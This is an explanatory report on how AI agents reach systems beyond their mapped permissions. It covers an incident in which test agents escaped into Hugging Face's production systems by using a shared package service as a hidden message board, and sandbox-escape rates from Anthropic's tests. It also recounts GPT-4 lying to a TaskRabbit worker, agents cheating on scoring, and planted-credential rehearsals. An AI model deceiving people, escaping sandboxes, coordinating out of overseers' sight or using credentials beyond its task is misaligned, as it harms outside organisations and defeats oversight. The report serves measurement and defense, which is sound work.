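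Leftover accounts can add up. Suppose the coding agent carries out 200 tasks a year and leaves a working account behind after one in every 20, or 10 accounts a year. If nine in ten of them still work a year later, roughly the survival rate GitGuardian found for leaked keys, the company has about 27 after three years, and the number eventually levels off near 100. The number of tasks and the share that leave an account behind are invented, and accounts that haven't been leaked might last longer.

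An agent that gets services through Stripe Projects is easier to track than one that signs up by itself, as Claude did for an email account in Anthropic's tests. Stripe Projects keeps a file listing each project's providers and resources, and a command shows their current state. A security team that could see those files for every project would have a good inventory of what agents had acquired. But the team has to know which Stripe account the agent used, and a developer may have signed in with a personal one.

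The same gap has already caused leaks on GitHub. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, reports more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published there openly. Many came from coding agents that needed to show reviewers a screenshot. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) explains that GitHub accepts such images only through a browser, while the agents work by typed command. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, the connections that appeared were:

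internal billing screen → screenshots → public repository in the developer's personal account → anyone

The screenshots showed billing records for a utility company. The agent ran on the employee's laptop and the repository was outside the company's GitHub organisation, so the security team did not see it. The images were still online when Glow got in touch. In 93% of the cases Glow found, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, which an inventory of company repositories would have missed.

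One agent's solution can also spread to others. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. Glow's figures can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many agents faced the same problem and did something else. But when Glow set up a similar task on a test project, Claude Code also created a public repository, so the cases are unlikely to be a string of unusual accidents.

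### People as edges

A person can do things that an agent can't, such as approve a request, issue a password or walk into a building. If the agent can get a person to do one of these things, that person is a route to new access that doesn't appear in any call graph.

The best-known early example is from 2023, when the nonprofit Alignment Research Center tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI. With help from a researcher, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model denied it, and the worker solved the puzzle. The test showed that a person could serve as an edge for a model, but a single staged test can't establish how often that would happen.

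An agent at work will more often deal with its own user, who may be the one looking for a way round an obstacle. In a second NordLayer case that TechRadar describes, an employee wanted an AI assistant to fetch information from Confluence, the platform that held the company's internal documentation. The assistant's official connection appeared to block those pages. The employee asked whether an API token could provide another route, and the assistant confirmed that it worked:

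employee → new API token → internal pages

assistant → new API token → internal pages

The idea came from the employee, who probably only wanted to get on with the job. Until the employee acted, an accurate list of the assistant's permissions would have shown no access to those pages. If the employee had copied one page into the chat, the assistant would have gained only that page, but a token can keep working after the conversation ends and let a program use part of the employee's authority.

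To include people in the estimate, a team would need to know how likely they are to help and how soon. Let p be the chance that a person ever agrees to a request, and let F(t) be the share of those who agree that have acted by time t. If an agent asks n people and they decide independently, the chance that at least one has helped by then is

1 − (1 − p · F(t))ⁿ

Suppose 5% of people would agree to help an agent, with a fifth of those acting within an hour and all within two days. If the agent asks 30 people, the chance that at least one has helped is about 26% after an hour and 79% after two days. A request that nearly everyone turns down can still succeed if the agent can ask many people and wait. These figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues who discuss the request will not, and one of them may warn the rest.

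The coding agent at the company with 40 systems can already write to an issue tracker that administrators read. If one of those administrators can act on every system, counting that person like any other edge raises the estimate from 5 systems to all 40. That estimate is too pessimistic to be much use, but leaving the administrator out assumes that nobody will ever grant a mistaken request. A company can use the formula to get a figure in between only if it knows p and F(t), and few companies have any record of how their staff respond to requests from agents.

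### Hiring strangers

Agents can also look for help outside the company. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets customers post paid tasks, and agents can post them through an API or the Model Context Protocol. The marketplace holds the payment until the customer approves proof of the work. Its suggested tasks include inspecting a shop front and collecting a package.

The site now claims more than 787,000 profiles. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) recorded a claim of 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of the launch, so the claimed number has grown by about 46%. Both figures come from the company, and a profile shows only that somebody signed up.

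The number of jobs is far smaller. On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar collected the 303 bounties then publicly visible, of which 99 (32.7%) had come through the API or the Model Context Protocol. This isn't a count of the jobs that agents decided to post, because a person can use either channel and a program can also post through the ordinary website. Some accounts look automated. One posted 20 bounties with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another, named "Cursor Agent", posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that developers might not know when an assistant posts jobs this way.

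*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings from 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Excluding advertisements and other posts that asked for no work left 779. Only 72 of these (9%) named an agent or bot as the customer, and they came from 20 display names. The drop from 32.7% in the first study to 9% is not good evidence of a decline, because the first study counted bounties that came through the API or the Model Context Protocol, while the second counted listings that named an agent or bot as the customer. In February these labels were nearly useless for identifying agents, since 300 of the 303 bounties named a human customer, including every one that had come through the API or the Model Context Protocol.

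Few jobs seem to lead to a hire. Customers had cancelled 531 of the 981 listings by the time YeckehZaare collected them. Mehta and Deshkumar give inconsistent figures for February. They write that 97.4% of bounties were wholly or partly filled, but they seem to have divided 295 filled places by 303 bounties. The bounties offered 12,049 places in total, so about 2.4% of places were filled. A table in the same paper lists the share as 0.8%. In August, YeckehZaare found only four open jobs across two rival marketplaces.

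Many people want the work, however. The median bounty in February drew 29 applications and paid $25. An agent with a small budget could probably find someone willing, though neither study measured how often hired workers do what an agent asks or how long they take. For now, hiring by agents looks rare, and much of what appears to be hiring by agents may be people using automated tools.

A hired person may give an agent access to outside accounts as well as physical labor. YeckehZaare found that 48.5% of the 779 tasks required action in the physical world, and 24.4% required workers to sign in to, verify or post from an outside account. Such an account may be years old and belong to a real customer, unlike one an agent has just opened.

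### Types that a team can list in advance

Before a run, a team can't list the edges the agent will create, but it can often list their types. It can then add a placeholder edge to the recorded graph for each type the agent can create, as though one already existed.

| Created edge | What the team can list before the run | What it can't yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Server in the company's own cloud | The roles the agent may attach, and what they reach | How many servers, and how long they will run |
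| Account with a provider in a catalogue | The providers, and what their services can do | What data the agent will put there |
| Repository or token under an employee's login | What that login allows the employee to create | Whether the employee will use a personal account |
| Help from a colleague | Who reads the agent's messages, and what they can do | Whether and when they will help |
| Help from a hired stranger | Whether the agent can post a job and pay for it | Who accepts, and what that person can do |

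The placeholder for a server is the most precise, because the company controls the roles. For a catalogue account, the placeholder has to include everyone the service can contact and all the data the agent could send there. It also goes out of date as the catalogue grows. Stripe Projects had 49 providers at the time of Banna's update and now has more than 60, so an agent allowed to use the whole catalogue gained new types of edge without anyone at its company changing a setting.

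Some placeholders will make the estimate too high, because the agent will never create most of the edges they represent. An overestimate is usually acceptable for safety, but not when the agent can hire strangers. The placeholder would then have to cover almost anything a member of the public can do, and an applicant might work for a supplier or hold a key to the building.

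## How wrong was the map in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, agents running OpenAI's models got out of a test of their hacking ability and into the production systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, have published accounts of the incident. Together, the accounts allow an unusually detailed comparison between a map and what agents did.

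### The intended map

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, a model must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI ran each attempt in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. According to OpenAI (2026), agents could reach the network only through an internal service that downloaded software packages from public registries and kept copies for agents to install. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company intended agents in most of its tests to work in isolation from one another.

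This design implies a short recorded graph for each run:

agent run → its own sandbox and test target

agent run → package service → public package registries

On this map, no agent could harm anyone outside OpenAI, so the estimated blast radius outside the company was zero. Multiplying that estimate by ten to allow for mistakes would still have given zero.

Much of the error came from how the map represented the package service. The map showed it as a place where agents fetched software, but agents could also leave text there for each other, and the service had its own internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched used the service as a message board in July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. The map had no edges between those agents. If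 each of them could reach every other through the board, there were 1,200 × 1,199 / 2, or 719,400, connected pairs.

### The connections that appeared

The dates in this table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and are in UTC. Workers are the servers that process datasets uploaded to Hugging Face, and clusters are groups of servers that a company manages together.

| Date (2026) | Connection that appeared | Latent or created | Who could have seen it |
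|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agent run → package service → other agent runs | Latent | OpenAI |
| 13 May | Agent with permitted internet access → exposed user credential → Hugging Face | Latent | The credential's owner, Hugging Face, OpenAI |
| 26 May | Agent run → package service → public internet | Latent | OpenAI |
| 26 June | Agents → new administrator accounts on the package service | Created | OpenAI |
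| 8 July | Agent runs → rebuilt package service → other runs and the internet | Latent | OpenAI |
| 9 July | Agents → unsecured application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud company | Latent | The customer |
| 9 July | Agents → their own relay inside that application → other services | Created | The customer |
| 9 July | Agents → exposed credential → an outside storage account | Latent | The account's owner |
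| 10 July | Agents → 14 exposed user credentials → Hugging Face accounts | Latent | The users, Hugging Face |
| 11 July | Hugging Face accounts → production workers (41 by the end) | Latent | Hugging Face |
| 11–12 July | Production workers → administrative access across clusters | Both | Hugging Face |
| 12 July | The Modal customer's application → Hugging Face's private network | Created | Hugging Face |
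| 19 July | Agents → credential material from earlier runs → administrator access to the package service | Latent by then | OpenAI |

The evidence is strongest for 7 to 13 July, the period METR studied. Most of the earlier and later rows are based only on OpenAI's account, although METR read one transcript from 26 June in which an agent gained administrator access and found a message board. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, so its counts are estimates.

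Most of the connections were latent, but OpenAI could not have found them all with an inventory. The exposed credentials were on public pages, so a search could have found them. Several other latent connections depended on previously unknown software flaws in both the package service and Hugging Face's systems, which an inventory could not have listed. A team can find such flaws before the run only by testing its own services as persistently as the agents will.

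Fixing a known flaw also didn't make the map reliable. Early on 6 July, OpenAI brought a rebuilt package service online after blocking the route that agents had used to become administrators. The rebuild also erased the agents' message board. About 47 hours later, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw, and by that afternoon they had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had believed the problem was fixed.

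Agents also left behind edges they had created. On 19 July, agents running a different model found credential material from the earlier runs and used it to become administrators again. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

### From one credential to 41 workers

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The post saved other agents a search but created no new access, because anyone could already have used those credentials. The next day, agents posted credentials taken from inside Hugging Face's production systems. The public could not have found these, so the post gave new access to every agent that read it.

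The board therefore brought the reach of each run close to the combined reach of all the runs on it:

R(a₁) ∪ R(a₂) ∪ … ∪ R(aₙ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the agents on the board. An agent that had found nothing could use what any of the others had found. The agents also tended to act together. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and estimates that over 90% of them joined it. About 700 agents took part in total. An estimate that treated each run as an independent failure would have been wrong about both how far one run could get and how many runs would do so at once.

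Agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face worker on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from that one worker to administrative access across several clusters, partly by using credentials already stored in the systems and partly by starting new programs with broad access. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

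The agents also used four accounts on four other services. They used one as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI says it found no evidence of wider effects on those services.

Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 163 an hour, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of them failed. But even a low success rate can add up when attempts take so little effort. If only one in a thousand actions had opened a new connection, the agents would still have gained about 18.

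The agent did less harm than its access allowed. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. Forlini also quotes a Hugging Face employee who said that every destructive command the agent sent to cloud services was simulated. But a blast-radius estimate has to cover what an agent with that access could have done, and administrator access usually includes the ability to delete things.

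### What each organisation saw

People at OpenAI had seen parts of the real graph weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed some instances of disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test. They recognized that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the wider research network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

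The second alert came on 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had knocked out the package service. After finding that agents had gained administrator control, responders took the service offline and rebuilt it. But the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July.

So OpenAI staff had observed the two most important edges missing from the map at least two weeks before agents ran their first command at Hugging Face. Correcting the map also required someone to tell the people deciding what was safe to run, and those people to recognize that a message board between test runs changed what every run could reach.

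Hugging Face's monitoring flagged the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous agents running a model that the company could not identify. Hugging Face could have planned for an attacker with a stolen user credential, but it had no reason to put a test at OpenAI on its map.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data. The harm had in fact spread from OpenAI to Hugging Face.

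Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems prompted a new investigation. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from the outside storage account and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials and found the same storage account in its own investigation. OpenAI now recognized that its agents were probably responsible, nine days after they had first run commands on a worker, and it said so publicly on 21 July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with new monitoring in place, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape.

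### How unusual were the conditions?

Several features of the test made an incident like this more likely. OpenAI had switched off the production safeguards that block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents were told to hack, but only an assigned target. About 95% of them ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and had never planned to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its usual safeguards. Many agents had budgets large enough to run for days.

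Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) correctly, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had answered correctly, since (0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47. METR cites a higher estimate from ExploitGym's developers, who think that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. The two figures need not conflict, because a model can sometimes get the right answer by another route.

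Unsolvable tasks don't fully explain why agents went to Hugging Face. OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, and OpenAI's later summary partly supports this. Most agents had already obtained the correct string by cheating. They continued because they believed that the scoring program would also check how they got it, but OpenAI's version didn't check this. A team that predicted the agents' reach from what the task required would have had no reason to include Hugging Face, because the agents went there based on a mistaken belief about the scoring.

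OpenAI later measured how much its production setup, meaning the instructions and software surrounding the model, would have helped. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, agents' tendency to compromise systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold with this setup. The technical report attributes the setup to ChatGPT in one passage and to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in another. "Could fall" also suggests a favourable case rather than an average. A large reduction is still plausible, because METR thinks the missing safeguards against hacking would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

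A reduction of that size would matter greatly to the company with 40 systems. If its coding agent used an unapproved connection in 3% of tasks, it would almost certainly do so at least once in a year of 200 independent tasks. At 0.03%, the chance would be about 6%. But across a million tasks at many companies, the lower rate would still produce about 300 cases. Production safeguards of this kind make an agent less likely to use an edge missing from the map, but they don't remove the edge, so the agent's reach stays the same.

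Other evidence suggests that the behaviour wasn't specific to hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open. It tried and failed to get internet access through the package service, but it left a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note asking other agents to upload it. These were ordinary office and research tasks with something missing, much like the failing test that needs data the coding agent doesn't have. But they involved OpenAI's research models, so they are weaker evidence about other developers' agents.

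*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a staged reproduction, extends the finding to other models. Its agents, including some running the open-weight model GLM 5.2, received an impossible hacking task and went outside the task's limits at very high rates. But they could read where to find the solutions in the task's documentation, whereas the agents in July had to work that out. The reproduction therefore probably overstates how often agents would look for solutions unprompted.

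Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, offer better evidence about everyday work. They rebuilt a reported case in which an OpenAI agent got into a restricted area of an Australian health data portal. Models from four developers could enter the area with a sign-in already saved in the browser, and they did in 14 of 15 sessions. None entered it in 30 control sessions. The test was small and covered only one situation, but many office computers have the same latent edge, a saved sign-in.

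The July incident was exceptionally large, but shared services like the one at its centre are common. Suppose the company with 40 systems runs ten coding agents that can all read and write to the same issue tracker. One of them finds a key to the billing system and pastes it into a ticket while explaining a problem. If the key is a bearer token and the billing system accepts it from anywhere inside the company, the other nine agents can now reach the billing system too. The recorded graph shows all ten agents connected to the tracker, but it counts the tracker as one system they can affect and has no edge from it to the billing system.

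## How often do agents use connections nobody gave them, and can a team measure the rate?

Incidents like the one at Hugging Face show that agents can use connections missing from a map, but not how often this happens, because nobody publishes a list of the runs in which nothing went wrong. AI developers, testers and vendors have measured several rates, from 39% to about one in 120 million. Most of that spread comes from differences in what they counted.

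### Sandboxes with a way out

The most detailed figures concern Anthropic's models. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a routine job inside a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something useful outside it. Each scenario in effect contains a latent edge that is easy to find and a reason to use it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes. The jobs are system administration tasks, some of which the agent can't finish from inside the sandbox. The bait is an important file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service. The instructions may urge the agent to search thoroughly or stress how much is at stake, but they never permit it to leave.

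Siren records whether the agent looked at or tried to reach anything outside, whether it used the bait, and whether it did so in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows, which Anthropic calls "misaligned use". Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives figures from Anthropic's testing before it released Mythos 5.2 for how often outside credentials or files were used. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* gives the figures for misaligned use, with a single range for the recent models.

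| Claude model | Used outside credentials or files | Misaligned use |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The two columns probably come from versions of the same test, although the pre-release testing covered more than 1,800 scenarios. The recent models also looked outside in 21–32% of scenarios. So the rate for Mythos 5.2 is at least 21%, 3.1%, or at most 1.6%, depending on the definition.

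The middle figure is the most useful for a blast-radius estimate. Clubic describes a typical case in which the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, convinced that its task allows this. If such a command deletes a database, the agent's belief doesn't reduce the damage. Reading alone can matter too, because an agent that opens a payroll file has already reached the data in it.

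None of these figures is a rate per working day. Infobae notes Anthropic's own warning that they don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Every Siren scenario has a way out, and most real tasks may not. The rate a company needs is a product:

P(use in a task) = P(opportunity) × P(use | opportunity)

An opportunity here means a working connection that the agent can find and a reason to use it. Siren presents an opportunity in every task and measures how often the agent uses it. If 1 in 50 tasks at the company with 40 systems offers an opportunity, the coding agent's chance of using at least one over a year of 200 independent tasks is about 12% if it uses 3.1% of opportunities, and about 79% if it uses 39%. An inventory of keys can lower the share of tasks that offer an opportunity, whichever model the company chooses.

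Anthropic ran Siren without the safeguards in its released products. Most customers will use Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards might not lower the rate much, since an agent that uses a key it came across during a routine job doesn't look much like it's hacking.

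### Rates from other settings

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. With only 43 runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%.

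Researchers also restarted one run from a particular point in its transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began an attack on a real GitHub project in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Every replay started after the agent had already reached that point, so the 83% is not a rate per run. But all four models started from the same point, so the comparison is good evidence that a team can't apply one model's rate to another.

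Searches of past runs give much lower figures. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that the first three incidents Anthropic found among its hacking tests involved six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. After finding a fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports no further case of similar or worse severity. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million, some 5,000 times lower than the first figure. The rate fell because the wider search added records of many other kinds of work, not because the models had become safer. Anthropic's first scan found signs of internet access that warranted a closer look in only 9.2 million of the transcripts.

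A rate can also be low because it is measured per response rather than per task. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, the model worked around automatic checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, and a long task can take hundreds. If a task takes 100 and each has a 0.01% chance of a workaround, about 1% of tasks will include at least one. That is a hundred times the rate per response, though still far below the 21% for the same model in the weakened sandboxes.

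GitGuardian tested whether an agent could find planted credentials, rather than how often it would use them. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* describes how GitGuardian's researchers pointed an agent at a mock repository containing nine credentials. They built the agent with ARTEX, a toolkit for simulated attacks, and gave it no special scanner for secrets. It found eight of the nine credentials in every run in which it investigated the repository. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the instructions asked only for a general security review. The model then declined to use the credentials it found.

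The agent found 89% of the credentials and used none. The article doesn't give the number of runs, and a team can infer little about other agents from the refusal. In early November 2026, Microsoft disclosed an intrusion in which an agent built on the same toolkit found a leaked secret on public GitHub and signed in with it. Five minutes after the search began, that agent was taking data from a store of keys.

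1Password, which sells software for managing passwords and keys, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that respondents at about four in ten organisations had noticed agents reaching data they weren't approved to access. Among developers who use agents, 33% said their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to non-human accounts with too many privileges.

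These answers are perceptions, and some respondents had little evidence to base them on. One network administrator said that records of what non-human accounts do are "basically nonexistent" at their company. Non-human accounts also include ordinary scripts, so agents may not have caused all of these incidents. Developers are better able to report their own habits, and 40% said they give agents access that persists after the task.

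### Why the figures can't be averaged

The share of companies where agents have gone outside their approval can be much higher than the share of tasks in which they do so, even when both figures describe the same behaviour. If a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a year and go outside their approval in 1 task out of 20,000, there is about a 39% chance that this happens at least once that year. A survey would find it at roughly four in ten such companies, but a test of a few hundred tasks would probably find nothing.

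Even if the published rates used a common unit, the tests would differ in tasks and permissions. Clubic reports that adding a description of the sandbox and six rules to the instructions made Siren's agents leave the sandbox 68–96% less often. The recent models then left in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, while Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter. The possible hundredfold drop with OpenAI's production setup is also evidence that a model has no single rate. An average of the published figures would mostly reflect which tests people ran.

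In 43–67% of Siren scenarios, the four recent Claude models voiced a suspicion that they were being tested, according to Clubic. The two older models did so in 29% and 36%. The newer models also behaved better in the test. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but it can't tell whether suspicion makes the models more cautious or training produced both the suspicion and the caution.

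Sonnet 5.5 said it suspected a test in 67% of scenarios and used outside credentials or files in 5.1%. If it used them only in the other 33% of scenarios, its rate there would be about 15%, which is three times the published figure but still well below the 39% for Mythos 5.

The calculation misses any suspicion that the model doesn't put into words. Anthropic also looked for unspoken suspicion, using tools that examine a model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that Anthropic's review of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a good objection, because a team would need that estimate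 to turn a test result into a forecast.

### Rehearsals with planted credentials

A team can get a more useful rate by testing its own agent on its own work in rehearsals, which are realistic tasks in a copy of the company's environment. The copy contains planted credentials that look like working keys but open nothing, and the team gets a record whenever anyone tries one.

At the company with 40 systems, the team could proceed like this:

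1. Copy the code repository, issue tracker and build server, including old tickets and configuration files, and replace every real key it can find with a harmless one.
2. Plant a few more keys where people tend to leave them. Each should be unique, so that the record shows which one the agent tried.
3. Give the agent tasks from the company's backlog, with the same model, instructions and tools as in production. Some tasks should lack something the agent needs, such as test data, and the agent should be free to stop and say so.
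4. Record separately whether the agent found a planted key, tried it, or reported it to a person.

The copy also needs a barrier around it, because the team may have missed a real key. Anthropic took a similar precaution with Siren, where an agent that escapes the first sandbox lands in a second one with no connection to the real world, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026).

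If the agent tries no planted key in 200 rehearsals, the team still can't confidently rule out a true rate of 1.5%. An agent with that rate would try no key in 200 rehearsals about 5% of the time, and it would have a 95% chance of trying at least one in the next 200 similar tasks. Real tasks will usually offer fewer such opportunities than rehearsals do, which lowers the risk, but a team that needs to rule out rare behaviour will need thousands of rehearsals.

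The team can also leave a few planted keys in its real repository during ordinary work. This produces evidence more slowly, but the agent has no artificial task to recognize as a test.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Planted keys let a team measure how readily an agent uses connections the team already knows about. The team can use the other connections that turn up in rehearsals to estimate how many of the agent's future connections will be ones nobody has seen.

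Suppose that in 2,000 rehearsals, agents use connections missing from the recorded graph 120 times, leaving out the planted keys and counting attempts that the barrier stops. These uses involve 14 different edges. Agents used five of them 108 times in total, three of them twice each, and six only once. Write n for the number of uses and f₁ for the number of edges seen exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is then

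P(the next use involves an edge never seen before) ≈ f₁ / n = 6 / 120 = 5%

To see why this works, suppose that one of the 120 uses, picked at random, hasn't happened yet. Its edge would be new only if none of the other 119 uses had the same edge. That is true of six of the 120, so the chance is 5%. The next real use is in almost the same position, so its chance of having a new edge is also about 5%.

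Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species missing from their sample. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of test inputs for other software. Each input corresponds to an animal, and each distinct behaviour of the software to a species. Böhme tested the approach on six open-source programs, over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found the estimates reasonably accurate.

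The estimate also gives an upper bound on the risk of a dangerous discovery. If no input has exposed a security flaw so far, an input that exposes one must show a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input exposes a flaw can't exceed the chance that it shows a new behaviour. Likewise, if none of the agent's 14 known edges leads to the production database, the chance that the next use of an unrecorded connection gets there is at most about 5%.

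The 5% is a share of uses, and the company will also want a rate per task. In the example, agents made 120 uses in 2,000 rehearsals, or 0.06 per task. Multiplying by 5% gives 0.003 new edges per task. Over 200 tasks, the chance of at least one new edge is about 45%, if real work resembles the rehearsals.

The 5% is imprecise because it is based on only six edges. By chance, there could easily have been three such edges, which would have given 2.5%, or ten, which would have given 8.3%. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/n, which for 120 uses guarantees only that the typical error is less than about 9 percentage points.

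### When the estimate fails

The method assumes that each edge keeps roughly the same chance of turning up. Böhme's fuzzer violated this assumption slightly, because it learned from its earlier inputs, but the estimates stayed accurate as the changes slowed down. Installing a new model changes those chances suddenly. Suppose the new model's first ten uses include four edges that no agent had used before, each seen once. Adding these to the old data gives an estimate of 10 / 130, or about 8%, while the new model's data alone give 4 / 10, or 40%. The 8% is based mostly on a model the company no longer runs, and ten uses are too few to make the 40% reliable.

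*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the risk estimate from security testing to attackers who have similar or fewer resources than the tester and a tool that is no more efficient. For agents, this means the measured rate applies only to a model that is no better at finding connections than the one used in the rehearsals. Companies usually change models to get a more capable one, so they should restart the count when they do.

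A change of task can also make the estimate unreliable, even if the model stays the same. An agent that moves from fixing tests to preparing invoices will read different files and run into different obstacles. Rehearsals also reveal only the behavior that their environment allows. Böhme compares this to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. If the copied environment has no sign-up pages, agents can't open accounts there, and the estimate will omit every edge of that kind.

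Agents that share what they find can make the estimate too low. Suppose ten agents all use a billing key that one of them pasted into a ticket. This adds ten uses to the total but no edge seen only once, so the estimate falls to 6 / 130, or 4.6%. Only one agent discovered the key, however, and counting the ten uses as one gives 7 / 121, or 5.8%. A single run can also use several edges, and Böhme describes a separate model for this case that treats the whole run as the unit.

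A team that counts created edges has to decide when two of them are the same. Suppose agents also open ten accounts with outside services. If each account is a separate edge, the example has 16 edges seen once in 130 uses, and the estimate is 12.3%. If all ten count as one type, only six edges were seen once, and the estimate is 4.6%. Counting by type suits a team that wants to know whether its list of placeholder edges is complete, while counting each account suits a team that wants to know how many unfamiliar accounts it will have to find and close.

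## How much can a few missing connections change the estimate?

How far an agent can get depends on where the unrecorded edges lead, as well as how often it uses them. At the company with 40 systems, the coding agent's recorded reach is 5. If the recorded graph lacks ten edges, all forgotten keys to the test database, the estimate is still correct because the agent can already reach that database. If the ten keys instead open ten systems outside the recorded reach, and those systems lead nowhere else, the true reach is 15. But if the graph lacks only one edge, from the code repository to the hosting platform, the true reach is 28, because the agent gains the platform and the 22 other systems it controls.

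A missing edge from u to v makes no difference if the agent can't reach u. If it can, the edge adds

ΔB = Σ w(x), over v and everything in R(v) that the agent could not already reach

Two missing edges can change the estimate by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the graph lacks one edge from the repository to an internal wiki and another from the wiki to the hosting platform. Restoring only the first adds one system, the wiki. Restoring only the second adds none, because the agent can't reach the wiki. Restoring both adds 24. A reviewer who checked them one at a time would probably call both minor. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) reports something similar from a map of administrator rights, where the systems that most helped an intruder spread were often unremarkable individually.

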